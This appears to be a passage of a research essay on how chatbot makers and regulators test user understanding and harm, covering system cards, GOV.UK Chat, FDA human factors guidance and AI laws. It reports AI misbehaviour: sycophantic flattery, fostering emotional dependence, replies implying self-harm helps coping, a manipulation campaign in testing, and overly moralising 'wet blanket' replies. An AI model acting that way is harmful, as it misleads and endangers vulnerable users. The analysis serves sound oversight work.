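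The card also describes testing by *red teamers*, people who try to provoke bad behaviour. Because of their early findings, OpenAI made emotional reliance one of the first areas it worked on, and the company says later rounds of testing confirmed that its fixes were robust. This is somewhat reassuring, but the card doesn't give the number of test conversations or define what counted as a failure.

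### When simulated and real users disagree

A month later, OpenAI released an update despite a statistically significant drop. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 6 update to ChatGPT, describes long test conversations in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. The table compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version of the model it replaced. Each score is the share of the chatbot's messages that broke no rule.

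| Subject | June model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The drop was significant only on self-harm, where the share of messages that broke a rule rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on any of these subjects in online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

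This seems to conflict with the promise of May 2025, since the company launched when an indirect measurement looked bad and the online results looked good. But the online evidence was better in August 2026, when OpenAI looked for bad replies, than in April 2025, when it mostly counted signs of approval. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also a poor guide to real ones, so there was some reason to give more weight to evidence from live use.

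Because few conversations concern self-harm, a small online experiment might not include enough of them to reveal even a tripling. OpenAI gives neither the size of the experiment nor a margin of error, so readers of the card can't tell whether the company had strong evidence that the model was safe or hadn't seen the problem yet.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI also published separate tests for users under 18 for the first time in the August card. The company sets stricter limits for teenagers on emotional reliance, sexual content, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and services. The chatbot should not role-play romance with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It should encourage those who need support to turn to parents, teachers or other trusted people.

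On emotional reliance under these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921, compared with 0.937 for the June model. The score for eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the new models and the older ones. If that statement covers the eating disorders score, the set of prompts was probably small, perhaps 50 or fewer judging by an ordinary significance test. A test with so few prompts would also fail to detect most moderate drops.

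OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, reports that OpenAI built the under-18 rules into post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves, so that the model would apply them more consistently. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the tests for teenage users, including emotional reliance. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

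OpenAI ran those tests with its under-18 protections on. In everyday use, the protections apply when a ChatGPT user is known or predicted to be under 18. A lonely 15-year-old misclassified as an adult might therefore get different answers from the ones OpenAI graded. The rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships applies to users of all ages.

### A score for the text

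All these scores rate what a chatbot writes or says in response to difficult prompts. OpenAI repeatedly warns that they don't estimate how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. They also don't measure how users interpret the replies, and this limit matters more for judging whether people will trust, misread or depend on a chatbot.

The emotional reliance test grades individual replies, so it can miss reliance that builds up over many conversations. Suppose a user talks to ChatGPT every night for a month, and each time it listens kindly and suggests that she ring her sister. Every reply passes, but she never rings, and by the end of the month she confides only in the chatbot. The test would fail a cruder chatbot that signs off with "I'm all you need", even if its user dismissed the remark and closed the window.

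The scores are still useful. A chatbot that tells people it understands them better than their friends do could plausibly make some of them more dependent, and a grader can catch such a sentence in every new version within hours. But the cards give no evidence that a model with a higher score leaves fewer people dependent on it. OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning people to two versions with clearly different scores and measuring dependence over several weeks, much as Fang and colleagues did with voices.

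Accuracy tests also don't measure how people judge a chatbot's answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen to provoke them. Fewer errors should help users whether or not they check the answers, but the result doesn't show whether users can spot the remaining errors or have started checking less because the chatbot is usually right.

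OpenAI's scores on HealthBench, its test of health advice, partly account for the reader by penalizing long answers. Grading against a list of good points favors long answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that unnecessarily long ones can be less useful to people. It therefore subtracts about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI calculated this penalty by running its models at different answer lengths and seeing how the scores changed. The penalty corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers, but it can't show at what length a reader would start to miss a word like "don't".

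In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) argues that pass-or-fail safety scores also hide how far a model puts pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. Keough audited eight versions of Google's Gemini, scoring 8,830 responses on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific refusals were. The scores agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.78), so a finer measure seems practical. Such a scale might show a chatbot becoming slightly more flattering with each update, even if every version passed. But human raters scoring a transcript may not feel the pull of flattery aimed at someone else.

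### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

After the April rollback, OpenAI kept an earlier version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In August 2025, it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed that decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. The model they missed was not the update withdrawn in April, though it also had a reputation for sycophancy.

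In January, OpenAI (2026) explained the episode by saying that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, improving their personality and letting users choose a "Friendly" style or adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, on the grounds that the replacements were ready and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

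The 0.1% figure may understate how much people wanted the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. If the company counted all users, most of them couldn't have chosen it. If one user in twenty subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also doesn't measure how much each of them would miss the model.

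For attached users, the change meant losing a conversational partner they knew. Some of the complaints that Dai and colleagues collected after GPT-5's release expressed grief over lost conversations. These users can reasonably argue that removing a chatbot overnight could do the most harm to people who have come to depend on it. An adult who finds comfort or good company in a program may also not want its maker to decide that the comfort is unhealthy. OpenAI itself says it wants to treat "adults like adults".

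Critics can cite the same attachment as a reason to retire the model. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's style as complacent and people-pleasing. If people loved the model because it agreed with them, their requests to keep it, like the thumbs-up clicks that misled OpenAI in April, are poor evidence that it was good for them.

With its new controls, OpenAI assumes that developers can remove a chatbot's flattery and keep its warmth, at least to some extent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's warmer models were less accurate, which is a reason to doubt this, though newer training may avoid the problem.

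OpenAI has published usage figures and a summary of feedback, but neither shows whether people were better or worse off without GPT-4o. To find out, it could have removed the model for a random half of its users a month early, asked both groups about loneliness and contact with friends, and compared their answers. Everyone was going to lose the model anyway, so the first group would have given up only a month of access. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that outside developers could still build products on GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT. It also gives March 11 as the date that GPT-5.1, one of the models meant to satisfy people who liked GPT-4o, left ChatGPT, less than a month after GPT-4o did.

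### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also tests for flattery and for harm to distressed users, and has changed its product before launch because of the results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai.

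A similar thing happened with the next version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with simulated users that the company's policy experts had designed. The model behaved appropriately throughout 60% (±14 points) of conversations about self-harm with no system prompt and 94% (±7 points) with the claude.ai system prompt.

Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, and sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help. These remarks appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm, so a simple pass-or-fail grade might have missed them. Unlike OpenAI's testers in April 2025, these reviewers could describe the problem precisely enough for the company to act on it. Before launch, Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt, which partly fixed the problem.

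The fix applies only to claude.ai users. If the hospital built chatbot B on Claude without writing similar instructions, its patients could get replies closer to the 60%. Anthropic urges developers to add comparable safeguards, but it can't ensure through its own release decision that they do.

Anthropic also tests for "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy but slightly more inclined to give such replies. A developer who measured only sycophancy could reduce it by making a chatbot disagreeable. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 22, 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

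Studies of ordinary users are harder to find. The only evaluations listed as "human-run" in the Fable 5.1 card's contents concern biological and chemical risks. In the November card for the next version, Anthropic again reports exercises with people in that area. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one, in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants' sense of how much the model had helped them was therefore a poor substitute for an expert's assessment of the result.

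When Anthropic assessed Fable 5.1 for manipulation, a version with its safety restrictions removed did well at running a simulated influence campaign on social media. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and the model's effectiveness against real people "has not been established". The same caution should apply to Anthropic's self-harm scores, which also come from simulated users.

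Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. The testers may well be right, but readers can find an answer clear and still misunderstand it, so a comprehension test would strengthen the claim.

Google examines influence on people mainly as a severe risk. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on "harmful manipulation", which it classes as a misuse risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The chapter includes testing by outside organisations. In a report on Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier, Google had called research on severe manipulation "nascent" and its own assessment exploratory. A model could pose little risk of such manipulation and still mislead someone who takes its agreement for a fair verdict on a family quarrel. Google may study such cases elsewhere.

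### Has a user study ever stopped a release?

None of these accounts describes a user study that stopped a release by itself. OpenAI justified the April 2025 update partly by users' approval in an A/B test, then withdrew it partly because of feedback after launch. It brought GPT-4o back because of complaints and retired it partly because few people used it. Online experiments reassured OpenAI about GPT-5.6 despite a bad test result. When Anthropic changed a product before launch, it acted on experts' reading of simulated conversations.

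A company may have held back or changed a chatbot because of a user study without anyone outside knowing. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a version that did badly in a study might never get one. A developer could also fix the wording, test again and report only the version that passed, and it would have commercial reasons not to disclose that an earlier version confused people. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence about what companies do in private, but it means hospitals and cities have no example to follow when they decide how many misled users are too many.

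## What do public services and regulators require?

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other dealings with the British government. It searches the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, and uses a language model to write an answer from the pages it finds. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it tested the chatbot on people. These accounts show the difference between telling users about a risk and checking that they have understood it.

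### A trusted name

The Government Digital Service tested its chatbot on colleagues, then on a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people to try it. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that 157 people answered a follow-up survey. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who checked a sample of the answers found them not accurate enough for GOV.UK.

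Some users of the GOV.UK chatbot played down or dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A user might double-check a tax deadline from a commercial chatbot but accept the same date from this one, even though it ran on an OpenAI model at the time.

Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three misunderstandings the team found among users. Some thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought it couldn't be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK, and others were sure they would spot any mistake.

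Neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate page before the chat had worked well enough. The team replaced them with messages inside the chat explaining that a language model can state false information confidently. The team timed the messages so that people could read each one before the next appeared, and asked people to choose "I understand" or "tell me more". It also developed a "check this answer" feature, which links to the pages each answer is based on.

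After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information, a much higher share than before. Some of the rise may be because the team also changed how it asked the question.

### From pilot to launch

Two public pilots followed. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. For the web pilot, the team also gave 99 people five timed tasks each, had 15 people keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 questions and answers. The chatbot sometimes gave no answer to a badly phrased question, so the team made it ask what the user meant.

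In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures appear to come from only 45 responses, about 7% of the people in the app pilot. With so few responses, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the survey doesn't clearly show that users liked the chatbot more than users did in the first experiment. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The assessors were strict, and many of the answers they marked as inaccurate dealt with only part of the question.

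The team put accuracy first and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds, even though people were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers.

However, its main tests of the chatbot don't measure how readers respond to the answers. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging changes: whether answers stick to GOV.UK content, address the question, are accurate, complete and consistent, and avoid embarrassing or inappropriate material. An update could do well on all six and still make people more willing to accept the wrong answers that remain, an effect Yazan and colleagues found with a warm style.

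Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record published in October 2025, lists the warnings and links among the safeguards against wrong answers and describes them as steps to make sure all users know that answers may be inaccurate. But the 2024 research suggests that about one person in five may not realise this. If that were still true, that would be about 1,600 of the 7,800 people who used the chatbot in its first seven weeks in the app.

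Those seven weeks were a trial. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) explains that the team opened the chatbot to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, watched how people used it, and officially launched it on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot. A serious fault would have reached far fewer people than after a well-advertised launch.

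Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) says the team condensed three introductory messages about the technology and its mistakes into one "without losing clarity". New users see three screens, which explain what the chatbot is for, that it can make mistakes and its answers need checking, and how their data is used. The team based the design on several rounds of user research, but the paper gives no new figure for how many people understand the warning. Short warnings had failed before, so it would be useful to ask the 2024 question again.

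The same account reports that people found the chatbot more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be. The remark alone doesn't show whether they were right or gave it too much credit.

In August, the team still called GOV.UK Chat experimental. The team had planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the website later in 2026. Government Digital Service (2025) also describes early work on letting the chatbot carry out simple transactions. Someone who misunderstands an answer can check the guidance before acting, but may have less time to do so if the chatbot can act for them.

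British rules require some testing with people. *How your assisted digital support will be assessed*, official guidance for digital services, says teams must let people who need support try a service during its public trial and pass an assessment before the service goes fully live. The trial should therefore include people who struggle with technology. But a team could meet the requirement by giving those people good help, without measuring how often they believe a wrong answer.

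### Watching people use medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed method of looking for users' mistakes. In *human factors* testing, researchers watch people use a device and treat their mistakes as possible signs of faults in its design. The agency issued its latest guidance on this, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026.

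A manufacturer first identifies the *critical tasks*, such as setting the dose on an insulin pen, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It then recruits people who resemble the intended users, gives them the final design and no more training than real users would get, and watches them perform these tasks in realistic conditions. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as patients and nurses.

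Researchers record errors and near misses, then ask participants what they think caused them. Some critical tasks depend on knowledge that researchers can't observe, such as knowing when not to use the device, so they test comprehension by asking participants about the instructions and warnings. A manufacturer therefore can't show that a warning works just by printing it on the box.

This final round, called *validation*, takes place before the device goes on sale. In a draft on what manufacturers should submit, the FDA gives the goal as eliminating harmful errors or reducing them as far as possible. There is no general pass mark. If even one person in 15 takes ten times the right dose because two buttons look alike, the manufacturer should consider changing the buttons.

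Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If only one user in 100 would make it, the chance is 14%.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* explains that a manufacturer does not have to do this if it gives reasons why a new device has no critical tasks. The FDA's advice is also not legally binding, but a company that ignores it must persuade the agency some other way.

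The hospital could use the method for chatbot B even if no regulator asked it to. Recognising that swollen lips need emergency help would be a critical task. The hospital could give 15 patients aged over 75 the case of the man taking lisinopril, let them question the chatbot, and see whether they decide to call an ambulance. If two of them decided to wait until morning, the hospital would ask what in the reply had reassured them.

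A chatbot is harder to validate than an insulin pen because the pen's buttons are the same for every participant. Chatbot B might give one patient a clear warning but put it in the fourth paragraph for the next, where it is easy to miss. The hospital would need to test more conversations and repeat the tests when the model changed.

### Advice on AI therapists

On 6 November 2025, an FDA committee of outside advisers discussed medical devices for mental health that use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content). According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee considered an imaginary chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with major depression who had refused therapy. The patient would use it alone at home.

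The advisers wanted the product to tell patients clearly that it was not a human therapist, and they wanted warnings about overuse. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they also wanted trials that compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and measure both patients' symptoms and how well they cope with daily life. Researchers should also count how often the chatbot misses signs of danger.

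The advisers wanted stronger evidence for a version sold without a prescription, especially if it diagnosed people itself. They warned that patients might treat the chatbot as a person and form an unhealthy attachment to it. They were even more cautious about children and adolescents.

Several people at the meeting doubted that reminders would have much effect. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association noted that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, one of the advisers, argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias and that regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, replied that some bond is expected in therapy and that a good design directs it towards treatment. In his team's randomised trial of Therabot, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders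 improved.

The committee only gives advice. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the meeting that it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the agency does not regulate most available AI mental health tools.

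The main reason is that US law defines a medical device by its *intended use*. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a device, but the same chatbot sold as a general assistant usually isn't, even if Ruth talks to it about her despair every night. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a US health research centre, told the committee that the line between wellness products and mental health devices is flawed, because a vulnerable user can quickly move from mild problems to a crisis. Ruth's safety depends more on what she uses the chatbot for than on how the company describes it, but a regulator that went by use alone might have to treat every general chatbot as a medical device.

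### Duties to tell and duties to test

Newer measures in the European Union and the United States cover chatbots that make no medical claims, and mostly require companies to disclose information. The table lists these disclosure requirements separately from any duty to test or report.

| Measure | What companies must disclose | What they must test or report | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That people are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | No test of what people understand | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
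| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk systems) | Enough for the system's overseers to stay aware of automation bias | No specific test of whether overseers catch mistakes | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 243 | That a companion chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Yearly reports on crisis referrals and safety procedures, from 1 July 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
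| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Nothing to users | Seven companies had to describe how they test and monitor chatbots | Orders issued in September 2025 |

Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. The notice must be clear, but companies don't have to check that anyone has understood it. GOV.UK Chat's early users knew they were trying an AI, yet some still believed it couldn't be wrong. A chatbot in an EU country could comply with Article 50 without correcting any of these users' three misunderstandings.

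Article 14 is the part of the Act that names automation bias. It covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules to claimants would usually fall outside it. The article seeks to protect the staff who oversee the system, and the provider must enable them to remain aware of this bias.

Awareness may not be enough, because wrong suggestions badly misled the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures they set in advance. A provider could choose to measure the share of wrong suggestions that staff accept, and a regulator could reasonably press for this, but the Act doesn't prescribe it.

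The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The later date in the table applies to AI built into products such as medical devices.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, the law could cover some general chatbots that the FDA's rules don't. It excludes bots used only for customer service.

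If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind them to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for half an hour every night and confides in nobody else would not get the break reminder. Disclosure may also fail to reduce attachment, since people can find a reply very empathic even when they know an AI wrote it.

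SB 243 also requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to publish its details. The yearly reports will include how many times a company referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if the chatbot got better at noticing distress, or if it began to refer people who didn't need help. It also won't show whether anyone contacted those services. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives companies a reason to comply, but they can do so without studying what users believe.

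The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, came closest to asking about such studies. On 11 September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harms of companion chatbots before and after release, particularly for children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer, but they did not have to start testing, so a company that had never checked whether teenagers thought of its chatbot as a friend could say so. The commission could still learn from the answers which voluntary tests companies run but do not publish.

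### Would compulsory studies slow useful services?

If regulators made companies test what users understand, some useful services would arrive later. At the FDA meeting, Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi uses voice recordings to screen for depression, said long regulatory cycles were hard on start-ups. Another executive complained of the cost to small firms. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that such products are low-risk and that existing rules are enough. All three had a commercial interest, but people who can't get a therapist also lose out when a helpful product is delayed.

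Either side could cite GOV.UK Chat as an example. It officially launched nearly three years after its first prototype in July 2023. In that time, anyone who could have used it had to search the website or ring a helpline. But an earlier launch would have given people a less accurate chatbot that some of them thought could not be wrong. The published accounts don't show how much of the delay came from studying users, and the app pilot took only four weeks.

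A second objection is that a compulsory study could be out of date by the time it was finished. Zuckerman told the committee that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an agency short of staff. Jacobson suggested that developers keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits how they test. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen distrusted checks after release, and said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

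Regulators could match the required study to the possible harm, as the FDA does with critical tasks. A chatbot that suggests recipes would need no study. One that explains appeal deadlines could need a short test with 15 people from each main group of users whenever its model or style changed substantially. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression should have to run a full trial. Developers could also release a new version to a small group first, as the GOV.UK team did.

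Even a short test is worth the delay only if such tests find problems often enough. Suppose an update to chatbot B corrects a mistake that harms two patients a week, and testing the update on people takes a week, so the delay would harm two patients. Suppose also that one in ten such tests reveals a new misreading that would have harmed five patients a week for ten weeks before anybody noticed. Testing would then prevent harm to five patients on average, so the hospital should run the test. If only one test in 50 revealed such a misreading, testing would prevent harm to one patient on average, and the hospital would do better to release the update at once and watch closely.
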